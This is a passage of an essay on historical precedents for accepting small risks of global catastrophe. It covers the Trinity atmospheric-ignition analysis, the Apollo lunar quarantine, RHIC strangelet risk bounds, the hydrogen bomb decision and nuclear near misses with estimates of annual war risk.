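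Next they needed the chance that two nuclei react when they meet. Physicists express this as a cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The three had no measurements for nitrogen on nitrogen, so they used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, as if every collision produced a reaction. The measured cross sections for nitrogen reacting with neutrons and alpha particles were only about an eighth of a barn even at their peaks. In one version of the calculation, the physicists reduced the 2 barns at low energies to allow for electrical repulsion between the nuclei. In a more pessimistic version, they ignored the repulsion.

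The rate at which each nucleus gains energy is then

gain = ½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section and v is the average speed at which nuclei approach each other. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. At very high temperatures it is convenient to state the temperature as an energy too, and 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. At that temperature v is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, and the gain is about 1.3 MeV per nucleus every millionth of a second.

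The losses come mainly from electrons, which gain energy when hot nuclei collide with them and give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. The X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists argued that even if a fireball were large enough to trap the X-rays, filling it with radiation at the required temperature would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the reactions could supply.

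They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. A value above 1 means the air cools faster than fusion heats it. The factor is very large at low temperatures, because few nuclei have enough energy to overcome their repulsion. It falls as the temperature rises, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which the three described as disquieting. That margin is thin if the inputs are best guesses, but more comfortable when the reaction rate is deliberately overestimated.

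They also asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. The heated region has to be large, because otherwise the fragments from each reaction fly out before sharing their energy. The report puts the minimum at a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. Heating just the nuclei in that much air to 10 MeV takes the energy of roughly 18 billion tons of TNT, while Trinity released about 21,000 tons. To supply that much energy, a fission bomb would have to split about a million kilograms of plutonium or uranium. The Trinity device contained about 6 kg of plutonium and split only part of it. Much of a bomb's energy also leaves as radiation instead of heating the nuclei.

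This second line of defence was weaker than the first, because bombs were about to get bigger. The report warns that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, since burning deuterium loses less of its energy to radiation. Even so, the largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet device of 50 megatons (50 million tons of TNT) in 1961, released less than 1% of the energy required. The physicists calculated that even if someone built a bomb of the necessary size, which they put at more than 1,000 cubic metres, and a reaction began, Compton scattering (named after the same Arthur Compton) would put it out. In a big enough fireball, X-rays collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

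They also checked other fuels. An explosion over the sea could raise clouds of steam, adding hydrogen to the air, but reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen didn't change the result.

The report's conclusion is less confident than its abstract. It calls it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread, and considers unlimited spread even less likely. But it leaves open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do catastrophic damage worldwide through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support, the report calls further work "highly desirable".

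That work came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data mattered. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed, and a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much deuterium as the sea contains.

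So the danger was never real, and the physicists' conclusion was right. But whether they made a good decision depends on what they knew in 1945 and how much doubt they were willing to accept.

### Compton's three in a million

The only number anyone has offered for that level of doubt comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, which the novelist Pearl Buck based on a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton told her he would not have continued the project if the calculated chance that the explosion would vaporize the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, so the project continued.

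The number has changed in retelling. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited three in a million in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the probability of disaster. Horgan's addendum gives "slightly less" than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller. Buck reported both a limit and an estimate that fell just below it, and the two need to be treated separately.

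The estimate is almost certainly baseless. Bethe replied to Dudley that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reaches a similar view, noting that LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no result from which one could derive it. The calculation compares energy gained with energy lost. Turning it into a probability would require judging how likely it was that the physicists had made a mistake or overlooked a reaction, and there is no sign that the physicists made such a judgment.

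It is harder to say whether Compton set such a limit. Kent thinks he probably gave Buck the figure. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected her article, although a correction would have been easy and the article made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Kent infers that Compton thought the Allied war effort could justify a risk of at most about three in a million. When Kent asked Bethe about this in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

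There are reasons to doubt Buck's account. Nautilus observes that many of his quotations match passages in Compton's memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Compton's silence about the article is also only limited evidence for it, since he died three years after it appeared. On the other hand, Bethe recalled that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculation nor Konopinski's better one, and that Compton remained afraid. Compton might well have invented a round number to describe how sure he had needed to be.

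Buck also reports Compton saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that rules out any such risk, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

Compton's limit became public 14 years after the test, in someone else's words. It may show what one senior physicist later thought tolerable, but it does not show that anyone applied it in 1945, so treating it as a wartime rule would be too generous to Compton.

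### Castle Bravo

Even careful calculations by experts can be badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos, the laboratory that had also developed the Trinity bomb, had predicted a yield of about 5 megatons, but the bomb produced 15.

The lithium in the fuel was about 40% lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) explains that the scientists' model left out the reactions of lithium-7. In the explosion, neutrons struck the lithium-7, and it fed the fusion reaction. Another bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, about three times the prediction, for the same reason.

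The explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers and endangered ships outside the expected danger zone. Fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat beyond the area the Navy had closed, and one of its crew died. It also fell on Rongelap and other inhabited atolls, whose people had not agreed to take part in the test.

Bravo's designers had nine more years of experience and better data than the Trinity team, but they still left out a reaction that tripled the yield. The argument that the atmosphere would not ignite was open to the same kind of error, since it depended on having found every reaction that mattered. LA-602 did miss a reaction, though not one that could have ignited the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke point out that it did not consider how neutrons from a bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Nuclear tests in the following years roughly doubled the proportion of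 carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

The comparison has limits, though. The Bravo team was trying to predict a yield and underestimated it by treating lithium-7 as inert. LA-602 examined whether a disaster was possible, and it deliberately exaggerated the reactivity of nitrogen to make one look more likely. Tripling a bomb's yield would not have overturned the paper's main result either, because energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Bravo is a good reason to distrust a claim of impossibility from a new and untested model, but it does not show that Trinity was a near miss.

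### What Trinity is a precedent for

The Manhattan Project's leading theorists did not think they were accepting a small chance of destroying the world. Bethe said in 1982 that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute", and in 1991 that it never crossed his mind during the test. Compton may have accepted a tiny risk, but the only source for this is Buck's article. Someone defending a risky technology might argue that the project accepted a small chance of destroying the world and that most people think it was right to go on, but the history gives little support to the first of these claims.

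The record fits better with a refusal to proceed until the danger looked negligible than with acceptance of a large risk. Teller raised the possibility of igniting the atmosphere three years before the test, Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to cross the country, and at least two people worked on whether it could happen. Even this description is somewhat generous, because nobody stopped work while the question was open, and no surviving rule specified how sure the physicists had to be. The test date depended on diplomacy, as Groves insisted on 16 July so that President Truman would know the result as he began negotiating with Stalin at Potsdam.

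The project's leaders did accept a different risk on other people's behalf. They knew the explosion would produce fallout, and Carr describes a detachment of 144 soldiers that stood ready to evacuate nearby residents. When rain threatened to bring radioactive dust down on the residents, Oppenheimer and Groves delayed the test by an hour and a half, but they did not warn them. The army had prepared two false press releases about an exploding ammunition dump, one of which mentioned gas shells in case it had to evacuate people, and it issued the milder one.

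Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he found no evidence that the scientists ever told civilian leaders about the fear of igniting the atmosphere. Hitler may have heard more about such a danger than the American president did. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. However, Germany gave up on a wartime bomb mainly because it could not build one in time.

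A public debate in 1945 would have revealed the bomb to Germany and Japan. A confidential review by physicists outside the project was possible in principle, but most of the people who understood the problem were already part of the project. Secrecy was harder to justify after the war. Before an underwater test in 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe seemed "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Bridgman admitted that he was no nuclear physicist, and his main worry was a public backlash against science. His letter reached Groves, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything. Bethe published a reassuring article that March, but the detailed calculation stayed classified until the 1970s.

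The people who judged the risk wanted to build the bomb, and everyone else who would have died if they were wrong had no way to check. They were right, partly because they could name the feared reaction, put an upper limit on its strength and compare that with a known rate of cooling. Someone who cites Trinity in favour of going ahead with another technology needs a comparable argument that its worst outcome can't happen. Where nobody can yet make that argument, Trinity counts in favour of waiting.

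## How small a chance of global catastrophe is acceptable: Apollo quarantine and particle colliders

The Trinity physicists could argue that the atmosphere would not ignite. Other projects have gone ahead without such an argument, or with one that critics disputed, and someone had to decide how small a chance of disaster was acceptable. NASA faced that decision in the 1960s, when nobody could rule out that astronauts would bring harmful microbes back from the Moon. Physicists faced it around 2000, when critics asked whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth.

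### Microbes from the Moon

Most scientists in the early 1960s thought the Moon was lifeless. But a conference of scientists and officials in July 1964 concluded that nobody could rationally exclude life there, and that failing to find any would not prove its absence, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. Knowing what smallpox and measles had done to peoples never before exposed to them, the participants agreed that anything returning from the Moon should be quarantined. Deccan Herald, drawing on the work of the historian Dagomar Degroot, reports that they expected the quarantine to leak and hoped at best to slow any microbes until somebody found a remedy.

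NASA's *Apollo Lunar Quarantine Program* sets out the rules. Planners had to assume that dangerous microbes lived on the Moon. Astronauts stayed in isolation for at least 21 days, because most diseases known on Earth produce symptoms within that time. Rock samples stayed in quarantine for 50 to 80 days while technicians tested them on living things. Saving a human life took precedence over quarantine, so staff would have moved a critically ill astronaut to the nearest suitable hospital, even if the cause was a lunar disease that the quarantine was meant to contain.

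The quarantine's weakest point was the landing at sea. A committee of federal agencies and scientists overseeing the quarantine wanted a ship's crane to lift the capsule aboard unopened, with the crew inside. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) explains why the engineers refused. The crew would overheat in a sealed capsule in tropical waters. The load on the crane might reach 44,000 pounds in a swell, well above its limit of 32,000. A bacterial filter on the air vents would cut the airflow by about 83%, and a fan strong enough to compensate would add about 470 pounds to the spacecraft. Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences on the committee, suggested that swimmers fit a filter and a power pack from outside before anyone opened the hatch. NASA rejected this too, partly because the swimmers might get hurt.

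NASA relied on cleaning the cabin instead. The committee had heard that the air passed through filters 180 times a day, or about 470 times in 63 hours, and that the filters were 43 to 50% efficient. If each pass removed 43% of the dust, less than one particle in 10¹⁰⁰ would remain. But this holds only for dust that stays in the air and mixes evenly, not dust that clings to suits and equipment. After Apollo 11 returned, a technician in Houston picked up a film magazine and found his hand black with Moon dust.

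In principle, other agencies could have stopped the programme. The Public Health Service had legal authority to keep out anything that might carry disease. NASA spent more than 18 months negotiating over this power, and in August 1967 the agencies agreed not to act against the programme unless the committee unanimously recommended it. Because NASA had seats on the committee, it could veto any attempt to stop the programme. In return, NASA had to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken containment, except where the safety of the mission required it. Vishniac complained that Apollo was moving at a pace the committee could not stop.

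David Sencer, who chaired the committee, wrote to NASA's administrator in April 1969 that opening the capsule at sea violated the whole concept of containment. He accepted the plan anyway, provided the crew followed strict written cleaning procedures. According to NASA's history, he thought these procedures could make the risk "acceptably low", but the phrase is the historian's. Neither Sencer nor anyone else involved seems to have given a number.

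On 24 July 1969 the Apollo 11 capsule vented air during its descent, and the crew opened the hatch in the Pacific. Over the next few weeks, equipment failures in the Houston laboratory exposed 24 workers to lunar material, and they also went into quarantine. According to NASA's account, however, containment never failed. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (Degroot, 2023) reports that the agency had assured policy makers and an anxious public that no lunar microbe could escape. According to Deccan Herald, Degroot found that officials knew the quarantine probably would not protect the Earth, and concluded that it looked like a success "only because it was not needed". NASA dropped the quarantine in 1971, after three crews had gone through it. Plans for new landings have revived the subject, and EarthSky (2026) describes a proposal to build a quarantine facility on the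 Moon.

Comparing expected deaths is one way to judge whether NASA ranked the dangers sensibly. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. Suppose that lifting the sealed capsule had been certain to kill all three astronauts, which is far worse than anyone expected. Even then, opening the hatch at sea would have meant fewer expected deaths only if it raised the chance of killing everyone on Earth by less than about 1 in 1.2 billion. Many scientists may have believed the chance was smaller than that, but nobody had evidence that could support such a figure. NASA could have replied that the laboratory was going to leak anyway, so keeping the capsule sealed would have reduced the risk very little. That is a fair defence of opening the hatch, but it weakens the case for landing at all.

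Apollo is therefore a better example than Trinity of people going ahead despite a possible danger to the whole world. But it is a poor example of the world agreeing to such a danger, because NASA told the public that the danger was under control.

At a hearing in 1966, Congressman James Fulton suggested that the precautions were unnecessary because meteoroids had always been hitting the Earth. If material from space had already arrived many times without harm, one more arrival should add little danger. George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, answered that the heat of entry would have killed any organisms on the way in. But scientists have since found meteorites that came from the Moon, and the inside of a meteorite can stay cool, so Fulton's argument was stronger than it seemed. Physicists used the same kind of argument in the dispute over colliders.

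### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Newspapers and letter writers asked whether it could destroy the planet. The laboratory's director commissioned a review from four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek. Three others, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, wrote a separate paper that also covered planned experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

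Both groups paid most attention to strangelets. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. Nobody has observed one. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel nuclei, which are also positive, but a negatively charged one would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow.

Kent lists what a catastrophe would require. Stable strange matter would have to exist, and it would have to come in long-lived, negatively charged lumps. RHIC would have to be able to make one, and that lump would have to survive the collisions that slowed it down, then absorb nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical arguments against the existence of such lumps and against RHIC producing them. For example, a collision at RHIC produces extremely hot debris that flies apart,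 which makes it hard for a cold, fragile lump to form.

Both groups also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have been striking the Moon at enormous energies for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions could make dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago. The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, while a collider's two beams meet head-on, so the products can be nearly at rest. Dar's group therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually fall into stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae, and astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often.

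Arguments of this kind give an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate. Suppose 100 people eat a new kind of mushroom and none falls ill. The chance of illness is then probably below 3%, because if it were 3%, all 100 people would stay well only about one time in twenty. The result cannot show whether the true chance is 2% or zero. To get a bound of 0.001%, far more people would have to eat the mushroom. The Moon and the stars have likewise provided only a limited number of trials. If current physics is right, the true risk from RHIC was exactly zero, but the Moon's survival cannot show that.

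The size of the bound also depends on the assumptions. Busza's group calculated three bounds from the Moon's survival, using different assumptions about how strangelets form. Multiplying each bound by the 6 billion people then alive gives the number of expected deaths that it leaves open:

| Evidence and assumptions | Bound on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years | Expected deaths the bound allows |
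|---|---|---|
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, intermediate | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Supernovae, fast destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |

Even these figures understate how large the risk could be. On the most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays have subjected the Moon to the equivalent of about 100,000 of RHIC's ten-year runs. If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a fatal strangelet, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size. Kent pointed out in a note added in 2015 that 95% confidence requires a weaker bound. That bound is about 3 in 100,000, which allows 180,000 expected deaths.

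### Kent's limit

Both groups at first described their bounds as reassuring. Dar's group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade over 50 million decades gives one expected catastrophe, or about a 63% chance of at least one. Busza's group wrote that the supernova bound was 100 million times smaller than safety required. Multiplying that bound by 100 million gives two expected destructions of the Earth within ten years. In the first version of their paper, their most cautious lunar bound was 1 in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error".

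Kent suggests how such able physicists could have written this. If RHIC had been certain to cause a catastrophe, the expected number of fatal strangelets on the Moon would have been at least 10,000, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been at most e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out the possibility that RHIC was certain to destroy the Earth. But if the risk was 1 in 10,000, the expected number could have been as low as 1 and the Moon's chance of surviving as high as 37%, so its survival doesn't rule out a risk of that size.

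After Kent's criticisms, Busza's group revised their paper. They improved the most cautious bound to 1 in 100,000, removed the reassuring descriptions, and said they were not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable. They also conceded that some additional pessimistic assumptions could invalidate the bounds. They now relied on the theoretical arguments, which they considered sufficient.

Kent tests a risk by asking whether people would accept the equivalent number of certain deaths. He thinks the US government would never have authorised RHIC if it had been sure to kill exactly 120 people, say through a radiation leak. On the usual assumption that societies are averse to large losses, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. So the supernova bound alone could not justify the experiment. De Rújula, who led CERN's own safety panel,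 called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. He was right that no one expected 120 people to die. But the multiplication is standard in risk analysis, and without it one cannot distinguish a 2 in 100 million chance of losing everyone from the same chance of losing one person.

To find a stricter limit, Kent looked at British rules for burying radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it fell below 1 in a million per year. An accident at such a site would typically kill around five people. The world's population was about 1.2 billion times larger than that, so a consistent policy would require the yearly chance of killing everyone to be about 1.2 billion times smaller:

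10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

Kent treats this as an upper limit and thinks the acceptable risk should be well below it. Counting the loss of future generations would lower the acceptable risk much further.

The result depends on the choice of policy, and rules on radioactive waste are among the strictest. At 10⁻¹⁵ a year, the expected loss is one death every 170,000 years. Ordinary building work does far more harm than that, although mostly to paid workers. American rules for commercial rocket launches allow at most one expected casualty among the public per 10,000 launches, counting serious injuries as well as deaths. For a catastrophe that would kill 6 billion people, the equivalent limit is a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per launch. That is looser than Kent's figure but still more than a million times smaller than the supernova bound. Kent's exact number isn't worth defending,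 but regulators who applied the standards they already use for bystanders would not have called any of the RHIC bounds comfortable, because even the least cautious one is more than 1,000 times the launch limit.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A very small calculated risk raises a further problem, because the calculation might be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked this out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

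P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound and its stated risk applies. The second covers the case where the argument is flawed, which makes its stated risk meaningless.

As a made-up example, suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that reports of this quality have a serious flaw 1 time in 1,000, and that when they do, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The case where the report is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The total is roughly 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated risk. With 6 billion people, that means about 600 expected deaths instead of 6. If the scientists refine their calculation and report 1 in a trillion, the total barely changes. It would fall if outsiders checked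 the argument for errors, or if somebody found a second, independent argument.

Ord and his co-authors distinguish flaws in the underlying theory, in the model built on it and in the calculation. The Castle Bravo bomb exceeded its predicted yield because of a flaw in the model, and the omission of Moon dust from the cabin-air figures was also a modelling flaw. Kent's paper, a peer-reviewed article about careless treatment of collider risk bounds, contained a calculation error. The published version doubled the most cautious bound from Busza's group, and Kent corrected it only in 2015, after a law professor, Eric Johnson, queried the figure. The error did not affect Kent's conclusions.

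The weak point of the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which somebody has to guess. A mistake in a proof that a new kind of teapot will not destroy the world, for example, would not make the teapot dangerous. The physicists' reply to Kent is essentially that RHIC is more like the teapot than like Castle Bravo. Their case does not depend on a single calculation, because a strangelet could do harm only if several unlikely things were all true. If the physicists were wrong about one of them, the others would still be unlikely. On that view, the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw are both tiny, so their product is even smaller.

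I would not multiply the two sets of evidence together quite so freely.

The astronomical bounds depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and move, so an error in the theory could undermine both at once, as Kent notes. The physicists were still very probably right about RHIC, and Kent does not claim otherwise. He leaves open whether the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves, but he objects that the laboratory offered the public a different argument, which did not work.

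### Could any activity meet such a limit?

One objection to a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year is that nothing could meet it, so applying it would stop far more than colliders. Kent answers that nobody has shown this. Regulators already work with limits of 1 in a million, and he sees no reason why scientists could not push the risk from a specific mechanism many orders of magnitude lower. Brookhaven could have paid for more theoretical work and begun with cautious trial experiments before running the collider in full. If applying the limit consistently proved impossible, he would reconsider it.

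The formula for flawed arguments makes his answer harder to accept. To demonstrate a risk below 10⁻¹⁵, scientists would need to be almost inconceivably sure of their own reasoning, and they aren't that reliable, since even their published papers contain errors such as misplaced factors of two. The true risk of an experiment may well be below Kent's limit, but no safety report can prove it. It seems more practical to use the limit to decide how much checking an experiment needs, and who should do it, than to require proof that the risk is below the limit.

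Kent also concedes that his limit leaves out benefits. The chance that research at RHIC leads to a discovery that saves many lives is small, but it could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. But someone who argues this way is saying that the risk is worth taking, which is different from telling the public that there is no risk.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity strikes perhaps once in a billion years, so an experiment would pass if it added less than 1 in a billion per year to the danger people already live with. This applies Hansson's sheer size fallacy to human extinction. Kent compares it to an industry that kills 10,000 people a year defending itself by saying that everybody dies of something eventually. The supernova bound is 2 in a billion per year, so it would narrowly fail even this test.

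### Who decided

Brookhaven's managers chose the physicists who assessed RHIC, and the US Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, let the collider start in 2000. Kent understood that the government approved it partly on the basis of the first version of the physicists' report. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the revision, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

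No law required anyone outside the agency running an experiment to agree that its risk was acceptable. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, points out that American regulators often step in when a private company creates a 1 in a million chance of killing a single person, while federal agencies judge the risks of their own experiments. People harmed by a federal agency can sometimes sue it for money, but the law that allows this excludes decisions left to the agency's discretion and does not let a court order an experiment to stop. Compensation would also be useless if an experiment killed everyone. By 2016 Brookhaven had upgraded its RHIC collider and extended the collider's programme without a new safety assessment.

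CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) led to more lawsuits, mostly over the fear that it would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. Physicists expected any such black holes to evaporate at once. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano added that if collisions like the LHC's could create long-lived, dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have created them too, and they would have destroyed certain dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

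In the same year, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation in the LHC. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm gave the men no right to sue and that the US government did not control CERN. CERN has immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France, and answers to a council on which each member state has one vote. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010, saying that general distrust of established physics was not enough to show a danger. When Johnson reviewed the litigation in 2009, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe.

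Judges have good reasons to stay out of these disputes. They can't check the physics, and almost every expert who can has a career that depends on particle physics. A court that stopped experiments whenever somebody described a conceivable catastrophe would also stop much harmless research. Johnson suggests that judges examine how the safety case was made, including whether its authors had a stake in the result and how prone their work was to error, which courts are competent to do. The mistakes in the first RHIC papers were about probability, and a judge could have multiplied a risk of 1 in 10,000 by a population of 6 billion without knowing what a strangelet is.

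## Nuclear weapons since 1945 and what survival proves

Physicists could look to the Moon for evidence about whether a collider is dangerous, because that is a question of physics. The danger of nuclear war depends on the decisions and mistakes of governments, and it returns every year. People who cite nuclear weapons as a precedent usually claim that the world accepted this danger, and that the 81 years without a nuclear war since the bombing of Nagasaki in 1945 show it was tolerable.

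### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. In response, several scientists and politicians called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to start one. Oppenheimer chaired the group, and Conant and Fermi were members.

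In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing ones, and once its designers could ignite it, they could make it more powerful by adding cheap deuterium. None of the eight members present supported a crash programme. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that nobody should ever produce such a bomb, because "the extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage. They feared that radioactivity from just a few explosions might have worldwide effects. They also argued that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built and used the weapon.

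The other two, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought a pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect preparations once they reached the testing stage.

The committee did not oppose all nuclear risks. In the same report, it urged the government to study how to produce more material for atomic bombs, and to speed up work on battlefield atomic weapons. As Galison and Bernstein point out in *In Any Light* (1989), its members had supported slow work on the hydrogen bomb since early 1947 and did not explain why they now opposed it.

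The five commissioners then split three to two, and David Lilienthal sent their views to President Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Lilienthal and two others advised against building the bomb at that time. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to go ahead with the bomb, provided the military agreed. All five accepted that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb about as fast as the United States, and that radioactivity from perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the Earth's atmosphere.

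Supporters of the hydrogen bomb had a serious moral reply. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked how one hydrogen bomb that scorched 1,000 square miles differed from 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. A country already preparing to drop the 143 could hardly object to the one on humanitarian grounds. His comparison works less well against the other objection, that the hydrogen bomb had no upper limit. Atomic bombs needed scarce material and many aircraft, which limited the total damage a war could do.

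On 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes, Truman announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). He complained that the military was "blitzing" him into the decision, although History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests he had little real doubt about the outcome. On the day of the announcement he also ordered the review of American aims in peace and war that produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, so he committed the country to continuing the work before he had the review's results. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

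President Truman accepted the risk, choosing between factions in a largely secret debate. The advisers had asked him to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy, but Karl Compton, Arthur Compton's brother and head of the Pentagon's research board, wanted even the decision kept secret. When a reporter later asked Truman whether he agreed with McMahon that the country needed a soul-searching debate about the bomb, he told the reporter to read a statement by the Secretary of State. Soviet citizens had even less say in Stalin's programme than Americans did in Truman's.

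Voters in the United States, Britain and France have since kept electing governments that maintain nuclear weapons, long after the danger became common knowledge. This is a loose form of acceptance, since nuclear weapons decided few elections. It can't bind people in Brazil or Kenya, who never voted on any country's arsenal and might starve after a war between other countries. Hansson's standard requires a fair system that benefits those exposed to the risk, so a defender of nuclear weapons has to show that they made such people safer.

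### Near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small warning charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled that the exhausted captain thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank to the captain, helped calm the captain. Other veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing. The story reached the Western public only in 2002, which suggests that the list of known incidents is incomplete.

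On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five missiles were on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. If Petrov had reported an attack, that would have been one step towards disaster, but several others would have had to follow. His superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from ground radar, and nobody knows what they would have decided.

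In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow, but the message had not reached the crews. Officers activated the briefcase that President Yeltsin would have used to order a nuclear strike, then saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Relations with the West were fairly good that year, and the same alarm during a crisis would have been more dangerous.

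### Estimates of the yearly risk

Researchers turn incidents like these into probabilities by splitting the path to war into steps. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, did so for one path in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in 50 years that could have started something like the Cuban missile crisis, or 6% a year. He put the chance that such an event grows into a full crisis at one in three. For the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon he allowed 10 to 50%, and for the chance that one use leads to all-out war he allowed the same range. The low and high results are

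0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% per year,

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% per year.

Only the first figure is based on a count, and that count is just three. The last two are Hellman's judgments, and they account for the whole 25-fold range.

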